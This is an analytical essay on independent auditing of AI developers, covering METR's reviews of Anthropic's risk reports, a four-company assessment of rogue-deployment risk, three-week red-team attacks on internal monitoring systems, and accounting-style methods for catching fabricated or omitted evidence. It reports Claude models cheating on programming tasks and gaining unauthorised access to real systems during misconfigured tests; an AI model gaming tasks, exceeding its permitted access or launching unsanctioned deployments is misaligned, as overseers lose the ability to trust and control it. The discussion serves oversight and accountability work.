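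METR had some evidence of its own, collected for other purposes. While measuring how long a task the models could handle, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough, because METR used different infrastructure for the two models and checked for cheating somewhat differently. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but METR thought that if Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught it, the assessment might also have missed worse behaviour.

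Anthropic's private answers both eased and added to METR's concerns. One issue METR had rated significant was whether some of Anthropic's training tasks reward models for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned the tasks for this, and METR downgraded the issue to minor after learning more about the results. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic told METR that people had done a basic check of those tasks and that they looked no worse than the rest.

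Anthropic also told METR that an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had problems with its method, and that the model was probably less capable at this than the published result indicated. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. The second inference is reasonable, but it means Anthropic lost a little of METR's trust by volunteering a mistake.

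METR wrote two versions of the review because Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft. The revisions removed two significant and six minor issues. In its summary, METR (2026) recommends the review of the earlier text, from 11 February, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. The later version gives a better idea of the finished argument, but someone who reads only that version learns less about how well Anthropic argued before outside review.

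METR thought that disclosing the five redacted passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. The partial exception was one passage from which it thought Anthropic could release some information with little harm. METR also reworded a minor criticism of its own to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed the model's scale and training.

### An incident nobody knew about

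METR added that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That was reasonable evidence about the public product, but something had already gone wrong during a test, and neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have known about it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them a real connection. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

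Anthropic had missed the fourth incident because its search, which relied on an AI agent, overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

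The January case shows that "no known incidents" is weak evidence until somebody has searched properly. METR made nearly the same point in October 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents to make its statements about finding none more convincing. The January case doesn't refute METR's conclusion in March, because it involved an early version of the model in a misconfigured test, and METR was judging the risk of a catastrophe.

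This was the same problem as with Acme's list of 12 products. Anthropic searched the transcripts it thought were relevant, and the missing case was in another set. Anthropic found the case itself because it was preparing evidence for an outside reviewer. External review can help in this way even if the reviewer isn't especially clever, which makes the benefit easy to overlook.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

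METR was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report claimed that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it knew that field best. By then, the models did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

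The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 45%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous no. This makes the survey a poor way to support a claim that the risk of a catastrophe is very low.

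METR also thought the survey's wording might push people towards low answers. Its title referred to the threshold Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the table with the crucial question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Only respondents who gave worrying answers got follow-up messages.

Five people initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR repeated this account in its March review of the sabotage report, writing that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, but it didn't question whether they had really changed their answers.

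While METR was working on its next review, Anthropic shared details showing that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person had clearly been answering a different question, and that it had counted the missing answer as a no. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR wrote that it would be more accurate to say that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer directly.

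One answer out of 16 makes little difference to a survey this weak. Anthropic supplied the information that exposed the mistake, and there is no sign that it meant to deceive anyone. But auditors should worry that METR had read about the same survey two months earlier and repeated the error. METR had no particular reason to suspect strong pressure on the five employees, but even in May it had seen only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with them, not the messages themselves.

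METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mostly for reasons other than Anthropic's. METR had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that without this outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rejected the conclusion.

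Anthropic and METR disagreed more fundamentally about what Anthropic had to show. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI might speed up progress enormously without doing that, for example if it ran and analysed all the experiments while people only chose the direction. Ruling out full automation would then not address the relevant risk. METR said it was "uncertain" whether Anthropic's argument was sufficient.

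The review had no redactions, but its scope was narrow. METR didn't look at the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it said it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research is a good early indicator for those fields.

### Testing the models and the monitors

METR's work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, was narrower still. Anyone can download, run and modify these models, and OpenAI can't recall them after release, so the tests beforehand have to be good. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations for the experiments that OpenAI had run on the models under its safety framework, together with OpenAI's follow-up. Reviewing a method can improve a test before the company relies on it, but it doesn't establish whether the company then reports the results correctly.

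A few months later, METR got to test models the companies hadn't released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR ran its own evaluations on these models and on public ones. It then sorted the evidence into means (the harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

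METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

This was broader and more independent than the reviews of Anthropic's reports, because METR chose the question and assessed the companies themselves instead of arguments they had written. METR still depended on the companies for information about daily use and monitoring. It said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redactions were important to its conclusions, though it had left out some interesting supporting detail at the companies' request. METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't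 tell from the report which of the four was doing best.

The most direct tests were of the systems that monitor AI agents. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities.

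These exercises could find weaknesses that reading could not, because a company can describe a monitoring system accurately and in detail without knowing about a flaw in it. In the 2025 pilot review, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own examples but decided, after talking to Anthropic's researchers, that these examples didn't fit what the monitors were designed to detect. It relied on evidence from Anthropic instead. Two people attacking a system for three weeks may also miss weaknesses, so finding none would not have shown that the system had none.

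In July 2026, METR also outlined the questions that an outside investigation of real incidents involving misbehaving AI agents should answer, the access it might require and how to share the findings. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about patterns across the industry. Incident investigators start with a known failure, so they can more easily tell where to look than they could in an ordinary review.

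### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's next risk report led to two very different METR reviews. The lighter one examined whether the models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about this risk in eight main claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not an independent check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from very low to low.

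*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Their review had no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic checked it before publication. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. Because the reviewers had only the report, they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but not whether the evidence was correct.

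The other review, which METR published on 5 November, covered automated research and drew on much deeper access. METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data from its 11-week assessment. It was unsure whether the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That doubt concerns how Anthropic applied its own criteria, and METR could hardly have reached it from the public report.

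For the wider assessment, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of model progress, and interviews with researchers, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat. Besides its benchmark estimate of 1.9, METR judged overall that AI capabilities at the company were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Its range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

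METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further. Readers can't examine this part of the assessment, arguably the most important, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the assessment's summary, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

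There seems to be a trade-off between how much evidence a reviewer sees and how much of it readers can check. For the 2025 pilot report, METR saw relatively little non-public information, and the redactions were small. In November 2026 it saw much more, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from what METR published. The later finding is probably better founded, but readers have to trust METR more to rely on it.

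Neither autumn review shows what Anthropic's new embedded evaluators can do. Jurkovic and colleagues started theirs before Anthropic announced the embedding arrangement and didn't have the access it promises. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from that arrangement.

### What METR verified and what it assumed

The table sorts these reviews by how METR got its evidence. "Reading" means it assessed documents, and "questioning" means it also asked the company questions or interviewed staff. "Re-performance" means a reviewer repeats the company's own test or calculation, and "independent testing" means the reviewer designs the test.

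| Review | Kind of check | What METR tested or calculated itself | What it took from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Reading, questioning | Nothing new; it had older measurements of Claude models | How Anthropic trained the models; compute estimates; the absence of whistleblower reports |
| gpt-oss test method, October 2025 | Reading | Nothing; it gave advice on the method | The results of the experiments |
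| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Reading, questioning, some independent testing | Task length and cheating, measured for other purposes | Changes in training; the scan of training tasks and the check of the 4% it missed |
| Automated research, February report (review of May 2026) | Reading, questioning, some independent testing | Evaluations of Opus 4.6, done for other purposes | Survey results; summaries of the follow-up conversations |
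| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Questioning, independent testing | Evaluations of internal and public models | How companies used and monitored AI internally; trends in their progress |
| Monitoring at Anthropic (March 2026) and OpenAI (October 2026) | Independent testing | Attacks on the monitoring systems, three weeks at each company | Little, since the attacks supplied the evidence |
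| Misalignment, August report (review of October 2026) | Reading | Nothing | All the facts in the internal report |
| Automated research and acceleration, November 2026 | Reading, questioning, partial re-performance | A rate of progress, calculated from Anthropic's scores | The scores and other internal data |

Re-performance, which means rerunning a company's own test to see whether the result is the same, is the rarest kind of check. METR describes no case of it in its three reviews of Anthropic's reports up to May 2026. METR's independent tests partly make up for this. If Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was hopeless at programming, METR's measurements would have contradicted it. But a false statement about something METR couldn't measure, such as the rewards used in training, would probably have gone undetected unless an employee spoke up or Anthropic corrected it. The two errors described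 above, about the chain of thought and the survey, were both discovered because Anthropic supplied the correct information.

These reviews take several kinds of claim on the company's word or leave them out. One is what a company did during training, including how much computing power it used. METR also doesn't describe any search for models a company might have left out. In the four-company assessment, each company supplied what it presented as its most capable models, and METR's summary doesn't mention checking computing records that would show whether a stronger one existed.

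Reviewers have examined governance even less. A reviewer may ask whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR did in November, but none of these reviewers has used dated sign-offs and interviews to check whether a company followed its safety framework before a release. The company's statement that nobody has complained cannot replace that check.

The reviews also don't test whether safeguards against biological and chemical misuse are switched on everywhere they should be. SecureBio and government institutes test what models can do in these fields, but those tests don't show which filters a company applies to each group of users. Anthropic itself disclosed in its August report that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors' chats for about eleven months, The Next Web reported.

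Coverage of the companies is also uneven. Anthropic has had by far the most review, partly because it publishes the kind of report that METR can review. Of these reviews, none covers xAI, and only the four-company assessment covers Google and Meta. That assessment was designed not to compare them with other companies.

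## How can an auditor tell whether evidence was fabricated?

Anthropic corrected its own errors for METR, but a company that had made up a test result wouldn't correct it. To catch such a company, an auditor needs something to compare its evidence with, preferably a record that would have been hard to fake along with it.

Accountants have worked on detecting fabricated evidence the longest, and three of their international standards cover most of it: ISA 240 on fraud, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 505 on confirmation by outsiders. Under ISA 240, as auditors have long applied it, an auditor may accept a document as genuine unless there is a reason to doubt it, and is not expected to be an expert on forgery. A well-planned audit can still miss a fraud, because people who commit fraud forge records, lie and collude.

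### Four ways evidence can mislead

Suppose a company reports that a new model refused 97 of 100 requests for help with a weapon. The company may have skipped the test and had a person or another model write the transcripts. It may have altered the transcripts, perhaps by deleting a paragraph in which the model starts to help, or staged the test, perhaps by tightening a filter just before the auditor's visit. It may have used real transcripts from a different model. Or the figure may be correct, but the company left out nine other tests with worse results.

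Fabrication includes inventing, altering, staging and misattributing evidence. Omission isn't fabrication, because everything the company shows is true, but it can mislead people just as badly and needs a different check. If a company cites 100 transcripts as evidence, an auditor who asks for them will discover if they don't exist. But the company could still supply all 100 if it took them from another model or hid nine bad tests.

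### The accountants' checks

The most basic check is to trace a reported figure back to raw records. For the refusal test, the auditor counts the refusals in the transcripts and then looks up each run in the server log, which should show the time, the model and the amount of text. To find omissions, the auditor starts with the log and checks whether the report accounts for every run. If the log contains 1,000 runs of a test and the report covers 100, the other 900 need an explanation. This only works if the log is complete, so the auditor has to test that too.

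Companies usually keep evaluation code in a version control system, which records each change and its date. The auditor can rerun the version the company used on the day of the test and look for changes made after the results came in. A late change may be an honest bug fix, but it looks more suspicious if, for example, it turned 12 failures into passes and no passes into failures.

Training leaves traces in several places, including the schedule of what each chip ran, copies of the model saved during training, and the code that set the rewards. With records like these, METR could have checked Anthropic's first answer about the chain of thought.

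ISA 500 treats evidence from independent outsiders as generally more reliable than evidence from the company. Under ISA 505, the auditor chooses whom to ask, sends the request and receives the reply directly, so the company cannot edit it. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing time an AI company used in a given week. An outside testing firm could confirm that it ran a test, and if the auditor asks for every test the firm ran for the company, the reply may also reveal tests the company left out.

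Outside confirmation helps only if the outsider is real and honest. US prosecutors have charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, a company that sold AI software, with defrauding investors and lenders. Prosecutors allege that the company invented virtually all its customers and revenue, which it put at $421 million for 2023. They also allege that employees and their relatives signed contracts while posing as customers' executives, and that friends and associates agreed to lie to the auditor, according to News India Times' *Former Chief Executive Officer and Chief Financial Officer of Nasdaq-Listed Company Charged*. If these unproven allegations are true, supposed customers might well have confirmed the company's claims when the auditor asked. The auditor would have had to find the customers independently and check whether any money had come from them.

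Even a genuine outsider may have an interest in how an auditor's questions about an AI company are answered. Amazon and Google, for example, both supply Anthropic with computing power and own stakes in it.

An auditor can rerun the test instead of relying on the company's records. Because a model's answers vary, the auditor should decide beforehand how far the results may differ. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 90% of 200 tasks, and the auditor's rerun gives 84%. If every result were an independent draw, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is weak evidence of fabrication. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a rerun at 60%, but the auditor would still have to rule out differences in the model's version, instructions or tools.

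ISA 240 also requires auditors to make part of their work unpredictable. At an AI company, an auditor could name 20 run numbers during a meeting and watch an engineer open the files, or send test requests without warning from an ordinary paid account. A week's notice would give staff time to clean up the records or fabricate a transcript.

An auditor can catch careless fabrication by checking dates. A transcript supposedly from March can't come from software released in May, and a sign-off on Tuesday can't be based on results from that Thursday. But file dates are easy to change, and they often change by accident when someone copies a folder. Dates from a system that the document's writer couldn't edit are more reliable.

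An auditor can check the minutes of a safety meeting against the calendar, the video-call log and the document's history, then interview the supposed participants one at a time. The best questions ask about specific details missing from the minutes, such as who objected or what was on the screen. Honest witnesses usually disagree about some details. If three people use the same odd phrase, they have probably talked to each other or read the same note, though there may be an innocent reason for that.

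Searching for duplicated text can expose copied evidence, but AI transcripts also contain a lot of legitimate repetition. Every run may start with the same instructions, and a model may answer the same question in nearly the same way. The auditor should remove the common parts and look for repetition that the test wouldn't produce, such as two long runs with response times that match to the millisecond.

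Some reports cite papers that don't exist. The auditor can look up the title, journal and authors, and write to the listed authors if the search finds nothing. Language models sometimes invent references, so a false one may only mean that somebody used a chatbot and didn't check its output. That's still bad in a risk report, because nobody at the company can have read the evidence. If the paper does exist, the auditor has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

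The table shows roughly which checks work against which problem, assuming the company hasn't also faked the record used for comparison.

| Check | Invented evidence | Altered or staged evidence | Evidence from the wrong system | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the report back to raw records | Strong | Works if the original survives | Works if the records identify the model | No use |
| Tracing raw records forward to the report | Weak | Sometimes | Sometimes | Strong if the records are complete |
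| Outside confirmation | Strong | Sometimes | Works if the outsider knows which model it was | Works if the auditor asks for everything |
| Re-performance | Strong | Works if the change affected the result | Strong if the auditor knows which model is running | Weak |
| Unannounced samples | Strong for large inventions | Strong against staging | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Dates and metadata | Good against careless work | Good against careless work | Sometimes | Gaps in numbering may help |
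| Separate interviews | Good for meetings | Good | Sometimes | Good if someone knows and talks |
| Duplicated text | Good if someone copied | Sometimes | Works if one transcript appears under two models | No use |

### A tenth of the tokens

Suppose Acme, the invented company with the thirteenth product, reports that it tested a model in 1,000 runs of about 2 million tokens each. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and AI companies count tokens to measure use and bill customers. The usage logs should therefore show:

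1,000 × 2,000,000 = 2,000,000,000 tokens

They show 0.2 billion, a tenth of that. Acme may have done 100 runs and invented the other 900, or done 1,000 runs that were a tenth as long. The total is the same either way, but the log would contain 100 separate runs in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

Before alleging fabrication, the auditor should exclude the more innocent explanations:

- The report and the log count tokens differently.
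- Two million was the upper limit for a run, and most runs stopped much earlier.
- The log covers only one of several accounts, data centres or weeks.
- Acme keeps only one log entry in ten, or has deleted the older ones.
- A contractor did 900 of the runs on its own account.
- Acme reused 900 runs from an earlier test, which is fine if the report discloses it and they involved the same model.
- Someone typed an extra zero.

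Acme's claim would still be false under some of these explanations, such as if it had reported an upper limit as an average or added an extra zero by accident.

The difference in counting is less far-fetched than it may sound. An AI agent works in steps, and at each step the model usually reads everything so far again. Suppose a run has 19 steps and each adds 10,500 tokens. The finished transcript contains 19 × 10,500 = 199,500 tokens. Someone who counts the text every time the model reads it gets

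10,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 19) = 10,500 × 190 = 1,995,000 tokens

The same run is about 0.2 million or 2 million tokens long, depending on how its tokens are counted. Many AI systems store text they have already processed and log it separately. A log of new text alone would show about 0.2 billion tokens for 1,000 such runs, and Acme's report and log would both be accurate.

The auditor can test Acme's explanation by checking whether the transcripts average about 200,000 tokens, the log contains roughly 19,000 requests, and the separate log of stored text accounts for the other 1.8 billion tokens. If the transcripts average 2 million tokens of fresh text, the explanation is wrong. Acme should give its explanation in writing before the auditor reveals which numbers would fit.

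An auditor can check more quickly still by asking for a few runs chosen at random. If only 100 of the 1,000 claimed runs took place, the chance that three randomly chosen runs would all be real is less than 1 in 1,000. Small fabrications are much harder to catch. If Acme made up only 10 runs, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 26% of the time.

A matching total wouldn't prove that the tests took place either, since Acme could have used 2 billion tokens for something else. Even if every innocent explanation fails, the auditor can report only that the logs account for a tenth of the expected tokens and that Acme couldn't explain the difference. Fraud requires intent, which a token count can't establish, and under ISA 240 auditors don't decide whether fraud has occurred in the legal sense. Regulators and courts decide penalties for false statements.

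### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 somebody applied several of these checks to hundreds of leaked audit reports from Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies pass SOC 2 and similar audits. Its customers included several AI start-ups. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023, and it raised $32 million in July 2025.

In late December 2025, a few hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email claiming that the company had exposed their confidential reports through a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. A group of customers examined the files, and one of them, writing as DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company had written the auditors' conclusions before any auditor saw the evidence. DeepDelver also alleged that audit firms had signed these reports without proper testing, and that Delve's software supplied fake evidence,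 including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. DeepDelver searched them for a sentence about security software from the section that describes the customer's own systems, and found it in 493. Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. The shared sentences don't make the reports identical, and companies that use the same software may well start from the same template.

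The test results are harder to explain. Of these reports, 259 were Type II, which require the auditor to test the controls. According to DeepDelver, all 259 had the same test procedures and conclusions. In every one, the auditor couldn't test the control for security incidents because the customer had reported none, and the sentence explaining this was missing the same word. According to the reports, no customer had lost a client or significantly changed its key staff.

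If each company had even a 5% chance of such a staff change during the audit period, the probability that none of the 259 companies had one would be 0.95^259, or about 1 in 600,000. It seems far more likely that somebody copied the sentence without checking whether it was true.

Some drafts also contained the auditor's verdict and test results before the customer had supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature. Other files looked like trials of a program that generated reports. Someone had typed the letter g into most fields of one spreadsheet row, and the letter appeared in the matching report. Another report had one audit firm's cover and a different firm's licence number.

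Filling in an auditor's conclusion in advance is bad practice, but if the text is only a draft, the auditor could still do the tests and correct it. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports and found that for one company, Ziina, the only difference was the audit firm's digital signature. The firm may still have tested everything and left the wording alone. The auditors' working papers, which should record who tested what and when, would be much better evidence than the reports.

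The allegations about fake evidence depend more on DeepDelver's experience as a customer. DeepDelver describes accepting prefilled board minutes, risk assessments and security incidents with a few clicks, and later discovering that Delve had marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither. Anyone with the leaked files can repeat the text searches, but for these events readers have to trust an anonymous and openly hostile former customer. DeepDelver also admits that their company kept quiet about false answers it had given in a security questionnaire.

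Delve denies the allegations. In December, Kaushik told customers that their audit reports were valid and blamed human error for the document's exposure. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports Delve's position that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly prefilled evidence consists of standard templates.

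On 3 April the founders released a video in which they blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, also quotes Kaushik accusing the posts of mixing fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context. According to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, Kaushik conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and offered free re-audits and a new network of auditors. Delve promised to state clearly on its platform that templates, including those for board meetings, are only starting points.

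The repeated text needs explaining whatever an attacker's motives were, but someone who stole the files could have altered them. Kaushik's December email, as DeepDelver reproduces it, makes it less likely that the files were entirely invented, because he acknowledged that the exposed document linked to draft audit reports. Templates are a reasonable explanation for similar policies but a poor one for identical test results, which an auditor is supposed to write after doing the tests.

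No court, regulator or professional body appears to have ruled on whether Delve or its auditors fabricated evidence. Y Combinator, a start-up programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with the company, but that doesn't establish fabrication. Accorp, the audit firm named on hundreds of the leaked reports, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate. Delve is a defendant in a proposed class action, but the case concerns a March data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports that the plaintiffs accuse Mercor, Delve and another vendor of negligently failing to protect personal information.

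*SOC Engagements*, in the Journal of Accountancy, advises auditors to look closely at contracts that shift professional judgement or access to evidence to a software provider. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has issued guidance to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the institute is watching firms that do many SOC 2 audits with outside software, and that Carl Mayes, its vice-president for ethics and firm quality, believes some rely on such software too heavily. None of this establishes what happened at Delve. In February, before the analysis of the leaked files appeared, the journal ran an article about promises of "fast and easy" SOC audits.

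A customer with a single report would have had little chance of spotting the repetition, but peer reviewers could, as could a large company that collects reports from all its suppliers. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends scrutiny when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents. IANS suggests that companies worried about their own claims pick 5 to 10 controls at random and check that the evidence exists and is current.

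### Two claims that failed an outside check

Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission challenged the claim, citing independent tests in which the tool was about 53% accurate. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time if half the texts came from AI. Workado settled, without a court finding that it had lied, and agreed not to make claims about the effectiveness of its AI products without competent and reliable evidence (Lustigman and Greenbaum, 2026, *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges*).

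The FTC's complaint suggests that Workado may have applied the 98% figure too broadly rather than invented it. The complaint alleged that the model behind the tool could only classify academic writing effectively, although Workado promoted it for a much wider range of texts. The 53% came from tests on general-purpose content. A company could honestly measure 98% accuracy on student essays and still mislead a customer who wants to check blog posts. An auditor who traced the 98% back to its raw data might find nothing wrong with the arithmetic, so the useful check was a new test on the kind of text customers have.

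In the Llama 4 dispute, the evidence was genuine but came from a different model from the one Meta released. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That score, which ranked second, came from votes for an "experimental chat version" rather than the model people could download.

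Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it hadn't completely hidden the difference. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

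Scores can also mislead by omission, even when every vote behind them is real. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed several of the paper's conclusions, but picking the best of many scores inflates the result. If 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the best score will on average be about 20 points too high. A reader can't notice the problem without knowing about the other 26 variants.

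### Proving which model the auditor tested

Cryptography can make it harder to swap one model for another. A cryptographic hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a company publishes the hash of its model file before an audit, the auditor can later recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed.

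A commitment adds secrecy. To commit to a message m, the company picks a long random number r and publishes

c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function. Later it shows r and m to the auditor, who recomputes c. The random number prevents guessing. If the company committed to a test score between 0 and 100 without it, anyone could hash all 101 whole numbers and see which one matched. An auditor can use the same method to fix the questions and the pass mark before the test without showing them to the company.

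A commitment only proves that the company hasn't changed something since it published c. It doesn't prove that a log entry was true when it was hashed, or that a hashed model file produced the answers. The company would also have to commit to the instructions, filters and tools around the model.

A zero-knowledge proof can close part of this gap by letting a company prove that an answer came from the committed model without revealing the model. These proofs take a lot of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, reported that proving one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the most capable models are thought to have many more of them. At that speed, the 1,000 long runs in Acme's report would be impractical to prove.

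Trusted hardware is much faster. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the company loads a model into a protected area, the chip computes a hash of the software and the model and signs it with the key. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the company's commitment. Engineers call this "remote attestation", which is unrelated to an accountant's attestation report.

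The auditor now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's physical security, which is awkward when the machine belongs to the company under audit. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *TEE.fail*, extracted the signing keys from recent Intel and AMD systems with a device that costs under $1,000 and sits between the processor and its memory. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about what is running. The attack requires physical access, which an AI company has to its own data centres. Cameras, seals or a data centre run by somebody else would make the attack harder.

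Even perfect hardware only identifies the model on the machine that the auditor checked, and customers may get a different one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested for this statistically by sending the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model, then comparing the distributions of answers. Of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from the original model's. This doesn't necessarily mean the providers were dishonest, since they may have compressed the model to save money or used different settings. For a secret model, the auditor would need access to a reference copy, perhaps on trusted hardware.

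None of these methods would have revealed the 26 other variants on LMArena, because each variant could have had a valid hash and signature. An auditor could require the company to number every test run and commit to it before seeing the result, so that a missing number would reveal a missing run. But the company could still hide runs by doing them on chips outside the scheme. To catch that, the auditor would have to account for all the company's computing power, as at AAL-4.

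## Does it matter who pays the auditor and who controls publication?

An auditor who knows how to catch a false claim may still have reasons not to look very hard. The company usually chooses the auditor, often pays the bill, and decides what the auditor can see. It may have a say in what gets published. The best evidence on whether this changes what auditors report comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where researchers could measure the pollution separately.

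### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Most of the plants relevant here hire and pay a private audit firm, which is supposed to visit the plant three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and wastewater. The rules look strict on paper. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its certification.

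Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them into a new scheme for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The other half carried on as before. The scheme had four parts:

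- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could neither pick a lenient one nor dismiss a strict one.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, whatever the readings were. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned to the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers call these repeat measurements "backchecks".
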